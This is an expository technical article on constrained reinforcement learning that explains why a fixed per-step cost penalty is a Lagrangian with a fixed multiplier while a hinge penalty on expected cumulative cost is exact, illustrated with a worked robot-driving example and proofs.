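# Why an exact penalty on expected cumulative cost is not a per-step reward

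## Expected reward, expected cost and a budget

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second quantity, cost, which measures whatever the designer wants to limit, such as collisions, fuel use or time spent near people. The agent should earn as much reward as possible while keeping its total cost, averaged over many runs, within a budget set by the designer. A common way to train such an agent is to "penalize the cost", which can mean two different objectives. The per-step penalty subtracts a weighted cost from the reward at every step. The hinge penalty applies only when the average total cost exceeds the budget, and it subtracts an amount proportional to the excess. For example, if the budget is 7 and the average total cost is 3, the per-step penalty still subtracts a weighted cost for all 3 units,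 but the hinge penalty is zero.

The literature often uses one name for both per-step penalties and exact penalties on expected cumulative cost. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) describes penalty methods as adding a cost penalty to the reward objective, which fits either. The difference is easier to see in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, 2026), which trains language-model agents under budgets on tokens, tool calls and steps. One of the rewards it compares falls linearly with cost from the agent's first action. Another stays flat up to the budget and then falls linearly. Both depend on the cost of a single run. Most safe reinforcement learning instead sets the budget on average cost over runs, and there only the per-step penalty amounts to changing the reward.

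### The constrained problem

At each step, the agent observes a state (such as a robot's position) and takes an action. The environment then returns a reward r and a cost c and moves to a next state. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. An episode is one run of this process, from a starting state until it reaches a final state or a fixed number of steps. A policy, written π, gives the probability that the agent takes each action in each state.

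Episodes vary, because the environment and the policy may both involve chance, so the theory works with averages. The expected cumulative reward J_R and the expected cumulative cost J_C of a policy are

J_R(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

J_C(π) = E[ c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … ]

where E is the average over episodes run with π, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight. When episodes have a fixed length, γ can equal 1, and the sums are then plain totals.

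With a budget d, the task is to maximize J_R(π) over all policies with J_C(π) ≤ d. This is a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). The standard treatment is Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, and current work still uses its formulation. Belouadah and colleagues, for example, give the same definition but allow several costs, each with its own limit.

A budget on J_C limits only the average cost across episodes, so a policy whose episodes cost 0 half the time and 14 the other half meets a budget of 7. This can be a weakness. Lamb and colleagues point out that if training pools one such constraint over tasks with different budgets, a policy can exceed the tight budgets and make up for it on the generous ones, so they write a separate constraint for each budget. The average is often the right thing to limit for costs like fuel or money, but it may not be for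 a collision that nobody survives.

### Occupancy measures

J_R and J_C look like complicated functions of the policy. They become simple once one describes a policy by where it spends its time. The occupancy measure of π lists, for every state s and action a, how often π is expected to visit that pair, with later visits discounted:

q(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ · P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

Here P is the probability under π, and Σₜ sums over steps. Some authors multiply q by 1 − γ so that its entries add up to 1; others, among them Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, keep a separate entry for each step of the episode. Neither choice affects the argument, which takes two lines. The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, so

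J_C(π) = Σₜ γᵗ · E[c(sₜ, aₜ)] = Σₜ γᵗ · Σₛ,ₐ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a) · c(s, a)

= Σₛ,ₐ q(s, a) · c(s, a)

The expected cumulative cost J_C is the sum over all state-action pairs of each pair's cost times its expected number of visits. The same derivation with r in place of c gives J_R. Both are therefore linear in the occupancy measure q, so if one occupancy measure is the average of two others, its J_R and J_C are the averages of theirs.

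Expected cost is linear in the occupancy measure but usually not in the action probabilities. Suppose a robot enters a room with probability p and, once inside, presses a button with probability b. If a press costs 1, the expected cost is p·b. This is 1 for a policy that always enters and always presses (p = b = 1), and 0 for a policy that never enters and would not press if it did (p = b = 0). Averaging the two policies' action probabilities gives p = b = ½ and an expected cost of ¼, but the average of their expected costs is ½.

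The entries of an occupancy measure are constrained because an agent can leave a state only as often as it arrives there. *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) writes these constraints as linear equations. Together with the requirement that no entry is negative, they define a convex polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces and corners. Solving a CMDP means finding the point in this polytope that maximizes one linear function while another stays below d. This is a linear program, a well-understood kind of optimization problem. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic and Scherf, 2025) classifies ordinary and constrained decision processes as linear programs over occupancy measures, and separates them from problems with curved objectives. The paper also notes that the problem is still difficult in deep reinforcement learning,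 because the map from a neural network's parameters to its occupancy measure is highly non-convex.

### Mixtures of policies

There is a way to average two policies that does average their costs. A mixture of policies draws one policy at random at the start of the episode and follows it to the end. If it draws π₁ with probability α and π₂ otherwise, then a fraction α of episodes are episodes of π₁ and the rest are episodes of π₂, so

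J_C(mixture) = α · J_C(π₁) + (1 − α) · J_C(π₂)

and likewise for J_R. Miryoosefi, Brantley and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints*, define mixtures this way and use the same identity for any number of policies and measurements. The occupancy measures average too. Quantities that are not expectations of something in the episode need not average: a policy that always costs 5 and one that always costs 10 both have zero variance in cost, and a mixture of them does not.

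In the standard setting, mixtures add nothing to what an agent can do. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* proves this for finite discounted problems: for any policy, even one that remembers the past, there is a memoryless policy with the same occupancy measure. In each state, the memoryless policy takes action a with probability q(s, a) divided by the sum of q over all actions in that state. For the robot at the door, the even mixture enters in half of the episodes and presses the button every time it is inside, so the formula gives p = ½ and b = 1. The cost is ½, the same as the mixture's.

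### A robot on ten stretches of road

As a small example of the trade-off, suppose a robot drives ten stretches, five open and five crowded, and goes either slow or fast on each. Going slow has zero reward and zero cost. Going fast has a cost of 1 on every stretch, with a reward of 3 on an open stretch and 1 on a crowded one. There is no discounting. The state is the stretch the robot is on, and its speed does not affect which stretch comes next.

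Let x be the expected number of open stretches that the robot drives fast, and y the expected number of crowded ones. Each lies between 0 and 5. Then

J_R = 3x + y

J_C = x + y = F

where F is the expected number of fast stretches of either kind. For a given F, the best policy spends its fast stretches on the open road first, where each unit of cost buys 3 units of reward, and turns to the crowded road only when the open stretches have run out. The best attainable reward is 3F up to F = 5, and 15 + (F − 5) from there to F = 10. Plotted against F, this is a line that climbs steeply to the point (5, 15), bends, and climbs more gently to (10, 20). The bent line is the frontier of the problem: no policy lies above it.

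| Budget d | Fast open stretches | Fast crowded stretches | Best J_R | Optimal multiplier λ* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 9 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 15 | anything from 1 to 3 |
| 7 | 5 | 2 | 17 | 1 |
| 10 | 5 | 5 | 20 | anything from 0 to 1 |
| 12 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 0 |

With d = 7 the best policy has F = 7 and a reward of 17. Many policies reach that point. The robot can drive fast on all open stretches and two chosen crowded ones. It can also drive fast on the open stretches and, independently on each crowded one, go fast with probability 0.4. A third option is a mixture that goes fast on the open stretches only (cost 5, reward 15) with probability 0.6 and fast everywhere (cost 10, reward 20) with probability 0.4. Its averages are 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7 and 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 20 = 17. The mixture satisfies the constraint J_C ≤ 7 even though four episodes in ten cost 10, which is over the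 budget.

With a budget of 7.5, a robot that never randomizes can earn at most 17, because it has to drive a whole number of stretches fast, while a policy that randomizes can earn 17.5. Efroni and colleagues stress that the optimal policy for a CMDP may have to be random. They also stress that the usual method of solving a decision process, working backward from the last step and picking the best action in each state, can fail once there is a constraint. The method can fail in this example because whether the robot should go fast on a particular crowded stretch depends on how much cost it incurs on the other nine.

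### The frontier and its slope

The frontier in the example gets flatter as the budget grows, and no CMDP's frontier gets steeper. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) prove this in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* by averaging occupancy measures. An even mixture of the best policies for budgets d₁ and d₂ costs at most the average of the two budgets and earns exactly the average of the two rewards, so the best policy for the average budget earns at least that much. The frontier is therefore concave, meaning that a straight line between two of its points never passes above it. For the robot, the best policies at d = 3 and d = 7 earn 9 and 17. Their even mixture costs 5 and earns 13, while the best policy at d = 5 earns 15.

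A concave frontier has a slope at every budget, or a range of slopes at a corner. This slope is the optimal Lagrange multiplier λ*, which measures the extra expected reward per unit of extra expected cost allowed. At d = 7, one more unit of budget lets the robot drive one more crowded stretch fast, for a reward of 1, so λ* = 1. At d = 3, the extra unit goes to an open stretch, and λ* = 3. Beyond d = 10, the robot already drives everything fast, so more budget adds no reward and λ* = 0.

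The frontier has a corner at d = 5, where an extra unit of budget would raise the expected reward by 1 and one unit less would lower it by 3, so the frontier has no single slope there. A number λ ≥ 0 is an optimal multiplier at budget d if the straight line with slope λ through the frontier's point at d lies on or above the whole frontier. Only one line meets this condition at a smooth point, but at the corner every line with a slope from 1 to 3 does, so each of those slopes is an optimal multiplier. Efroni and colleagues state the same fact for convex problems in general. Because they minimize, their optimal multipliers are the negatives of the slopes of such touching lines, which they call subgradients.

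When the slope is unique, the multiplier is the rate at which reward changes with small changes in the budget. *CLAUSE* (2025), which trains a question-answering agent with limits on tokens, latency and the number of graph edges it explores, interprets the multiplier on tokens as the accuracy gained per additional token. For larger increases in the budget, the multiplier gives only an upper bound on the gain, because the frontier may flatten. A lemma in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) shows that loosening a constraint gains at most the multiplier at the starting point times the change. Raising the robot's budget from 3 to 7 gains 8, while the starting multiplier of 3 gives a bound of 3 × 4 = 12.

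The touching line also limits how large the multiplier λ* can be. Suppose a known policy stays strictly under the budget. The line lies above that policy's point as well, so λ* is at most the difference between the optimal reward and the policy's reward, divided by the budget the policy leaves unused. Efroni and colleagues prove a bound of this form. For example, a robot that always drives slowly has cost 0 and reward 0. At d = 7, its reward is 17 below the optimum and it leaves 7 of the budget unused, so λ* is at most 17/7, or about 2.4. The true value is 1, so the bound is loose here. At d = 5, the bound is 15/5 = 3, which is the top of the range for λ*.

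All of this relies on the frontier being concave, which follows from being able to mix policies. *Position* (2025), a paper on constraints in deep learning, gives an example without mixing: minimize cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while sin x stays below a limit. With −cos x as the reward and sin x as the cost, the frontier is convex, getting steeper as the limit rises. Any straight line through an interior point of the frontier has some of the curve above it, so no multiplier exists for that point. A single neural network can have a mild form of this problem when it cannot reproduce a mixture exactly. Paternain and colleagues show that the resulting loss shrinks as the network gets better at approximating arbitrary policies.

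## A cost subtracted from each step's reward is a Lagrangian with a fixed multiplier

Under the per-step penalty, the agent receives r − w·c at every step, for some fixed weight w ≥ 0, and maximizes the expected sum. Because expectation is linear, this sum splits in two:

E[ Σₜ γᵗ(rₜ − w·cₜ) ] = E[ Σₜ γᵗrₜ ] − w · E[ Σₜ γᵗcₜ ] = J_R − w·J_C

The Lagrangian of the constrained problem looks almost the same. It subtracts from the reward the amount by which cost exceeds the budget, times a multiplier:

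L(π, w) = J_R(π) − w·(J_C(π) − d) = J_R(π) − w·J_C(π) + w·d

The two expressions differ only by w·d, which is the same for every policy, so the same policies maximize both. Training on r − w·c therefore maximizes the Lagrangian with the multiplier fixed at the designer's w.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) starts from the Lagrangian and derives the weighted reward from it. In this version, each step's reward includes the threshold as a constant. The agents run forever and maximize average reward, so the constant changes every policy's average by the same amount and doesn't affect which policy is best.

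The budget d thus has no influence on what the agent learns. Two designers who use the same w give the agent the same problem, even if one wants a cost of at most 5 and the other at most 7. *Position* therefore warns that lowering a penalty weight relaxes a requirement just as much as raising a stated limit, but the change is less visible and can pass for routine tuning.

The weight w also applies when the policy is already far under budget, so the agent keeps giving up reward wherever it loses less than w per unit of cost avoided. Sometimes the designer wants this. If the cost is fuel and fuel has a price, then w is that price and no budget is needed. A safety limit usually works differently. *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez et al., 2025) repeats an observation from earlier work that safety requirements saturate,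 meaning that once a system meets the threshold, reducing its cost further does not make it safer.

### The robot under different weights

For the robot on ten stretches of road, the per-step penalty gives

J_R − w·J_C = 3x + y − w·(x + y) = (3 − w)·x + (1 − w)·y

where x and y are the expected numbers of open and crowded stretches that it drives fast. Each kind of stretch now has its own term. The robot drives the open stretches fast if w is below 3 and the crowded ones fast if w is below 1. At exactly 3 or exactly 1, it makes no difference to the objective how fast the robot drives the stretches concerned.

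| Weight w | Fast open stretches | Fast crowded stretches | J_C | J_R | If the budget is 5 | If the budget is 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 1 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 5 over | 3 over |
| 1 | 5 | anything from 0 to 5 | 5 to 10 | 15 to 20 | on budget or over | under, on or over |
| between 1 and 3 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 15 | optimal | 2 unused |
| 3 | anything from 0 to 5 | 0 | 0 to 5 | 0 to 15 | on budget or under | 2 to 7 unused |
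| above 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 unused | 7 unused |

Any weight strictly between 1 and 3 gives the right policy for a budget of 5, but no weight singles out the right policy for a budget of 7. At w = 2, driving one crowded stretch fast would add 1 to the reward and 2 to the penalty, so the robot drives all five slowly, although the budget allows it to drive two of them fast. At w = 0.9, the robot drives everything fast and exceeds the budget by 3. At w = 1, the objective equals 10 for every F from 5 to 10, as long as the robot drives all the open stretches fast. The best policy for d = 7 is among these, but so are policies that leave part of the budget unused and policies that exceed it, and r − c alone gives a learning algorithm no basis for choosing among them.

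### Everett's theorem

The weight w = 2 fails for a budget of 7 but solves the problem for a budget of 5. Every weight w ≥ 0 similarly solves the problem for some budget, as Everett (1963) proved in *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources*. If a policy π_w maximizes J_R − w·J_C, then it earns the most reward of all policies whose expected cumulative cost is at most J_C(π_w).

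The proof is short. Take any policy π with J_C(π) ≤ J_C(π_w). Because π_w is a maximizer,

J_R(π_w) − w·J_C(π_w) ≥ J_R(π) − w·J_C(π)

Moving the cost terms to the right gives

J_R(π_w) ≥ J_R(π) + w·(J_C(π_w) − J_C(π))

The last term is a product of two numbers that are not negative, so J_R(π_w) ≥ J_R(π).

The argument works for any two functions on any set, so it doesn't depend on decision processes, a concave frontier or mixtures. Everett called the method "fail-safe" because every solution it finds is a true solution, though he conceded that it may not find one for every problem. *A Note on the "Fail-Safe" Properties of the "Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method"* (1965), a letter in the same journal, disputed the label with simple problems in which the Lagrangian is easy to maximize for each multiplier, but there seems to be no way to combine the results into even a rough solution of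 the original problem. The letter's objection is that the budget π_w uses may be far from the one required. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which guarantees only that π_w is the best policy for the budget it uses.

Brooks and Geoffrion (1966), in *Finding Everett's Lagrange Multipliers by Linear Programming*, give the conditions for solving the problem for a given d. The policy must maximize the Lagrangian at w. If w is positive, the policy must also use the budget exactly. If w = 0, it may leave some of the budget unused, as the robot with a budget of 12 does when it leaves 2 units. For d = 7, the conditions require w = 1 and a cost of exactly 7, but setting w = 1 does not guarantee that cost.

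### Setting the weight to the optimal multiplier

A natural reply is that the designer simply chose the wrong weight and should have used the optimal multiplier λ*. Spoor and colleagues state that with λ fixed at λ*, the Lagrangian problem is equivalent to the constrained one. There is a sound argument behind part of this. No policy lies above the touching line with slope λ*, so if π* is the constrained optimum, then for every policy π

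J_R(π) ≤ J_R(π*) + λ*·(J_C(π) − d)

When π* uses the whole budget, d equals J_C(π*), and rearranging gives J_R(π) − λ*·J_C(π) ≤ J_R(π*) − λ*·J_C(π*). When π* uses less than the budget, λ* is zero and the same inequality holds. So π* maximizes the per-step objective at w = λ*.

But other policies may maximize it too. The computer scientist Csaba Szepesvári, in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, calls the step from "π* is a maximizer" to "any maximizer will do" "seriously flawed". He points out that with the weight fixed, r − λ*·c is an ordinary reward, and an ordinary decision process always has an optimal policy that never randomizes. If every maximizer solved the constrained problem, this policy would too. But in some constrained problems every solution has to randomize, as in the robot's problem with a budget of 7.5. Here λ* = 1, and a robot that always drives fast maximizes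 J_R − J_C, but its cost of 10 exceeds the budget.

The extra maximizers come from the geometry of occupancy measures. *Position* notes that the weighted sum has a unique solution when a convex problem's objective is strictly convex, meaning curved everywhere. J_R and J_C are linear in the occupancy measure, so J_R − w·J_C has no curvature. A linear function on a polytope reaches its maximum at some corner. If it also reaches its maximum at a point that is not a corner, it is constant along a whole edge or face through that point. A budget that cuts through the middle of an edge puts π* at such a point.

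Szepesvári compares the situation to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob plays each move a third of the time, Alice wins nothing on average whatever she does, so always playing rock is as good a reply as any until Bob can adjust. In the constrained problem, the multiplier corresponds to Bob's strategy. If the robot drives everything fast at w = 1, its cost is 3 over the budget of 7, and an adjustable multiplier would rise. If it drives only the open stretches fast, its cost is 2 under budget, and the multiplier would fall. The multiplier would stay at 1 only if the cost were 7. With a fixed weight, neither adjustment happens, so nothing moves the robot's cost toward 7.

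With several constraints, λ* can be even less informative. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues describe an agent that monitors two regions, R₁ and R₂, from a base R₀. From the base it must go to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return to the base. It should spend at least a third of its time in each region and otherwise as much time as possible at the base. Choosing each move with a fair coin solves this, because the agent then spends a third of its time in each place. Now let the agent earn 1 per step at the base, λ₁ per step in R₁ and λ₂ per step in R₂. If both weights are below 1, it spends half its time at the base, which leaves less than the two thirds that the regions need. If the larger weight is above 1, it stays in that region for good. If both weights equal 1, their optimal value, every step earns the same reward and every policy is optimal, so even a designer who knows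 the multipliers exactly can't use them to choose a policy.

They keep updating the multipliers after training. The agent learns one policy that takes the current multipliers as an input. While the policy runs, each multiplier rises when the agent has spent too little time in the corresponding region and falls when it has spent enough. In their simulation, the agent switches between always staying in R₁ and always leaving it. Neither behavior satisfies the requirement, but over many rounds the share of time in R₁ averages to a third. For this to work, the agent has to keep a running record of its visits, which a fixed reward does not provide.

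### Sweeping the weight

The designer can also try several weights, measure the cost of each trained policy and keep the one that fits. There is some order to such a search, because a larger weight never leads to a higher cost. To see this, let π₁ and π₂ be maximizers at weights w₁ < w₂. Each does at least as well as the other at its own weight:

J_R(π₁) − w₁·J_C(π₁) ≥ J_R(π₂) − w₁·J_C(π₂)

J_R(π₂) − w₂·J_C(π₂) ≥ J_R(π₁) − w₂·J_C(π₁)

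Adding the two lines cancels the rewards and leaves (w₂ − w₁)·(J_C(π₁) − J_C(π₂)) ≥ 0, so π₂'s cost is no higher than π₁'s. The designer can therefore search for the weight by bisection, raising it when the cost is too high and lowering it when the cost is too low.

But the cost can jump as the weight changes. The robot's cost drops from 10 to 5 as w passes 1, and from 5 to 0 as w passes 3. For d = 5, the sweep succeeds with any weight between 1 and 3. For d = 7, bisection closes in on w = 1 but never reaches a cost of 7, because the cost is 10 on one side and 5 on the other. In a finite CMDP the frontier consists of straight pieces, so a sweep reliably solves the problem only for budgets at the frontier's corners and budgets so large that the constraint does not matter. *A Note on the Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Solution to an Integer Programming Problem* (1968) describes the same pattern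 in allocation problems with yes-or-no choices, where multipliers can produce an optimal solution only if it is an extreme point, or corner, of the convex set defined by the problem's linear equations.

Brooks and Geoffrion fill the gap between corners by mixing solutions that the search has already found. A small linear program finds the best mixture that meets the budget, along with the rate at which that mixture exchanges reward for cost. The method then maximizes the Lagrangian with this rate as the multiplier, adds any new solution to the list, and repeats.

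For the robot with d = 7, the search starts with two policies, always slow (cost 0, reward 0) and always fast (cost 10, reward 20). The best mixture uses the always-fast policy with probability 0.7, which earns 14, and the exchange rate is 2. Training at w = 2 produces a policy that is fast only on open stretches (cost 5, reward 15). The best mixture now uses this policy with probability 0.6 and the always-fast policy with probability 0.4. It earns 17, and the exchange rate falls to 1. At w = 1 no policy scores above 10, and both policies in the mixture already score 10, so the mixture is optimal and the search stops. Brooks and Geoffrion add that where randomizing is acceptable, the designer should have stated the problem in terms of mixtures from the start.

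The reward r − w·c does not contain d, so bisection and mixing enforce the constraint outside training, by comparing J_C with d between runs. This can take a lot of computation. *Position* reproduces a search for a neural network with half of its parameters removed, which took seven complete training runs to get within one percentage point of the target. Two runs bracketed the answer and five bisected the interval. Another experiment in the paper required a classifier to assign one class an average probability of at least 70%, and tested 20 weights spread over six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest weights gave an average of 54% or below, and the six largest gave 75% or more. The paper acknowledges that a finer sweep might have hit 70%, so this example shows how coarse the control can be but doesn't show that no weight works.

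Algorithms that adjust the multiplier during training move the loop inside the run. After each policy update, they measure the cost and set

λ ← max(0, λ + η·(J_C − d))

where η is a step size. *Position* points out that the fixed weight is the special case η = 0. With 20 step sizes on the same grid as the weights, 15 runs of the adaptive version reached the 70% target.

The largest test of fixed weights in safe reinforcement learning among these studies comes from Spoor and colleagues. They trained simulated robots with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10 on each of eight tasks, then selected a multiplier for each cost limit and compared it with adaptive rules over ten runs. The results for the four navigation tasks with a limit of 25 are:

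| Task | Average cost, fixed multiplier | Average cost, adaptive update as above |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | 4.75 | 19.94 |
| Goal | 25.48 | 25.52 |
| Button | 14.11 | 26.73 |
| Push | 28.05 | 25.35 |

The fixed multiplier misses the limit by about 20 on Circle and 11 on Button, although the researchers had selected it for that limit. The spread between runs is about 4 to 5 on both tasks, too small to explain these misses. Either a jump in cost near the selected weight or imperfect training would produce such a miss, and the experiment does not distinguish between them. On Circle, a second adaptive rule used nearly the whole budget but gained only about 2% more reward, because the frontier there is almost flat. On Button, the same rule stayed just within the limit and earned 5.41, against 3.79 for the fixed multiplier.

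### How recent papers describe fixed cost weights

Safe reinforcement learning papers often dismiss fixed weights in a sentence or two, for reasons of varying quality. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call it "intractable" to learn reasonable policies by penalizing unsafe interactions in the reward, because each penalty strength defines a different decision process. That reason is correct, but "intractable" is too strong, since each process is an ordinary learning problem whose solution, by Everett's theorem, is the best policy for some budget. The difficulty is finding the penalty strength that gives the budget one wants. The paper's own method uses a hinge instead.

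Belouadah and colleagues write that without careful tuning, penalty methods produce either overly conservative policies or persistent violations. This is true of the per-step penalty for the robot with a budget of 7, which is too slow at any weight above 1 and too fast at any weight below 1. But they also count the hinge of Zhang and colleagues as a penalty method, and in theory, a larger weight than necessary does not make its optimal policy more conservative.

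Other papers recognize the fixed weight as a form of the Lagrangian. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) discusses subtracting a weighted estimate of future cost from the estimate of future reward, and notes that this becomes a Lagrangian method if the weight adapts during training. *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (2024) treats its fixed-multiplier baselines as reward shaping. That term can mislead because a cost weight is meant to change the optimal policy, which the best-known form of shaping leaves unchanged. In the paper's experiments, fixed weights of 0.1 and 0.2 led to high violation costs, and larger fixed weights still led to more constraint violation than a learned multiplier did.

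*OSIL* (2026), which learns safe policies from recorded behavior, similarly reports that an adaptive coefficient consistently gave lower cost than a fixed one on a simulated navigation task. The results remained sensitive to how the researchers set the adaptive coefficient. Lower cost alone is weak evidence against fixed coefficients, because a larger fixed coefficient also lowers cost. A fair comparison would measure the reward each method earns at the same cost, or how close each comes to the limit.

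*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares an adaptive multiplier with a fixed one chosen on training tasks, using the same trained model for both. It warns that the two differ in penalty size as well as in whether the penalty responds to cost. In HalfCheetah, the adaptive multiplier lowered the violation rate by 0.022, but the fixed weight of 0.3 behaved almost like no penalty. In CarGoal, the adaptive multiplier lowered the violation rate by 0.023, but the reward also fell, as it might have with a larger fixed weight.

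## A hinge on expected cost is an exact penalty

A fixed weight on each step's cost leaves the budget out of the objective, and the hinge penalty puts it back in. For a weight β ≥ 0, the agent maximizes

H_β(π) = J_R(π) − β·max(0, J_C(π) − d)

If β is large enough, exceeding the budget never pays, and the policies that maximize H_β are the solutions of the constrained problem.

### What makes a penalty exact

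A penalty is exact if, at some finite weight, the penalized problem has the same solutions as the constrained one. With many other penalties, the solutions only approach the constrained ones as the weight grows without limit. *A Unifying Theory of Exactness of Linear Penalty Functions* (Dolgopolik, 2018) credits the idea of exact penalties to Eremin and Zangwill. *Single-loop Algorithms for Stochastic Non-Convex Optimization with Weakly-Convex Constraints* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) traces the hinge method to Zangwill (1967) and to Evans and colleagues (1973).

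Exactness depends on how much reward a policy can gain by exceeding the budget. Let R* be the highest expected reward within the budget. A policy over the budget scores R* or more only if its extra reward covers its penalty, so the two problems have the same solutions exactly when

(J_R(π) − R*) / (J_C(π) − d) < β for every policy π over the budget

The left side is the extra reward per unit of excess cost. Dolgopolik proves a local version of this condition, in which, outside the allowed region, the penalty has to grow faster than the objective improves. In a CMDP, the left side is at most the slope of a line from the frontier's point at d to a point further right. Because the frontier is concave, no such slope exceeds an optimal multiplier λ*, so any β above λ* is enough.

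### The theorem and its proof

Suppose π* solves the constrained problem and λ* is an optimal multiplier at budget d. If β ≥ λ*, then π* maximizes H_β. If β > λ*, then the maximizers of H_β are exactly the solutions of the constrained problem.

The proof follows the appendix of Zhang and colleagues, who state the result for the problem their algorithm solves at each policy update, with several constraints. With one constraint, and with J_R and J_C themselves, it runs as follows. For every policy π,

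J_R(π) − β·max(0, J_C(π) − d)

≤ J_R(π) − λ*·max(0, J_C(π) − d)  (step 1)

≤ J_R(π) − λ*·(J_C(π) − d)  (step 2)

≤ J_R(π*) − λ*·(J_C(π*) − d)  (step 3)

= J_R(π*)  (step 4)

= J_R(π*) − β·max(0, J_C(π*) − d)  (step 5)

Step 1 holds because β is at least λ* and the hinge is never negative. Step 2 holds because max(0, x) is at least x and λ* is not negative. Step 3 is the premise that π* also maximizes the Lagrangian at λ*. In step 4 the product is zero because either π* uses the whole budget or λ* is zero. Step 5 adds a penalty of zero, since π* is within the budget. The first line is H_β(π) and the last is H_β(π*), so π* maximizes H_β.

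For the second half, β > λ*. If a maximizer of H_β were over the budget, its hinge would be positive and step 1 would be a strict inequality, so it would score less than π*, which is impossible for a maximizer. Every maximizer is therefore within the budget, so its penalty is zero and its score equals its reward. That reward is at least J_R(π*), so the maximizer solves the constrained problem. Conversely, every solution of the constrained problem has the same reward as π* and no penalty, so it also maximizes H_β.

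### When the weight equals the multiplier

Zhang and colleagues claim identical solution sets for every weight at or above the largest multiplier, but their proof has a gap when the weight equals that multiplier. They suppose that an optimum of the penalized problem violates a constraint, use a chain of inequalities to show that π* does at least as well, and conclude that this is a contradiction. But every inequality in the chain allows equality, so π* may only tie with that optimum, which is not a contradiction.

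Ties can occur when β = λ*, which is 1 for the robot with a budget of 7. At β = 1, a policy that drives seven stretches fast scores 17, and one that drives all ten fast scores 20 − 3 = 17. Every policy in between also scores 17, so the maximizers include policies that exceed the budget by up to 3.

Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025) prove the result correctly in the appendix of *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization*, with a weight strictly above the multiplier, but the theorem in their main text that relies on it still allows equality. *Beyond Distribution Matching* (2026), a paper on supervised fine-tuning, has several constraints with separate weights, and it also requires each weight to be strictly greater than its constraint's multiplier.

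A designer is unlikely to hit λ* exactly, but a weight barely above it is nearly as bad. A lemma in *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) shows that a policy that exceeds the budget by v gains at most λ*·v in reward over the constrained optimum. Its score under the hinge is therefore at least (β − λ*)·v below the optimum. If training stops within ε of the best score, then

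v ≤ ε / (β − λ*)

For the robot with d = 7 and ε = 0.1, a weight of 1.1 allows an excess of up to 1, while a weight of 2 limits it to 0.1. *Convergence and sample complexity of natural policy gradient primal-dual methods* (2022) extends a similar bound on constraint violation from convex optimization to CMDPs.

At a corner of the frontier, the theorem applies to each of the optimal multipliers, so β only has to exceed the smallest one. When d = 5, the optimal multipliers range from 1 to 3, so any β above 1 gives the robot the right policy.

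### The robot under a hinge

The table gives the robot's best score for several values of F, the expected number of fast stretches, with the open stretches first.

| Budget d | Weight β | F = 3 | F = 5 | F = 7 | F = 10 | Best F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 9 | 15 | 17 | 17 | anything from 7 to 10 |
| 7 | 2 | 9 | 15 | 17 | 14 | 7 |
| 7 | 20 | 9 | 15 | 17 | −40 | 7 |
| 3 | 2 | 9 | 11 | 9 | 6 | 5 |
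| 3 | 3 | 9 | 9 | 5 | −1 | anything from 3 to 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 9 | 7 | 1 | −8 | 3 |

For a budget of 7, every hinge weight β above 1 makes the right policy the only optimal one, while no per-step weight does. Raising β from 2 to 20 makes the penalty for any violation ten times as large but leaves the best policy unchanged, because that policy incurs no penalty. A per-step weight of 20 would make the robot always drive slowly.

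The hinge can still be too weak to enforce the budget. With d = 3 and β = 2, two more fast stretches on the open road add 6 to the reward and only 4 to the penalty, so the robot ends up 2 over budget. Tightening the budget from 7 to 3 raises λ* from 1 to 3, so the designer has to check the weight β again.

A known policy strictly under the budget gives an upper bound on λ*, so one can choose a sufficient weight without knowing λ* itself. The bound depends on the optimal reward, which is usually unknown too, but any upper limit on that reward can be used instead. The robot's reward can never exceed 20, and driving everything slowly gives a reward of 0 at a cost of 0. So λ* is at most 20/7 (about 2.9) for a budget of 7 and at most 20/3 (about 6.7) for a budget of 3, which means weights of 3 and 7, respectively, are certain to work.

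Rajoriya, Pradhan and Rajawat (2025), in *Hinge-Proximal Stochastic Gradient Methods for Convex Optimization with Functional Constraints*, set their weight with a bound of this type. Their penalty averages the hinges of m constraints, whereas Zhang and colleagues sum them, so their weight must be m times as large. *Convergence and sample complexity of natural policy gradient primal-dual methods* describes the requirement as mild, because designers usually know some policy strictly within the limit.

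### The premise about the Lagrangian

The proof uses the structure of the decision problem in step 3. Over all policies of a finite CMDP, the constrained optimum maximizes the Lagrangian at λ* because J_R and J_C are linear in the occupancy measure and the occupancy measures form a convex set. Within a restricted class of policies this may fail, because the class may lack the mixtures that make the frontier concave.

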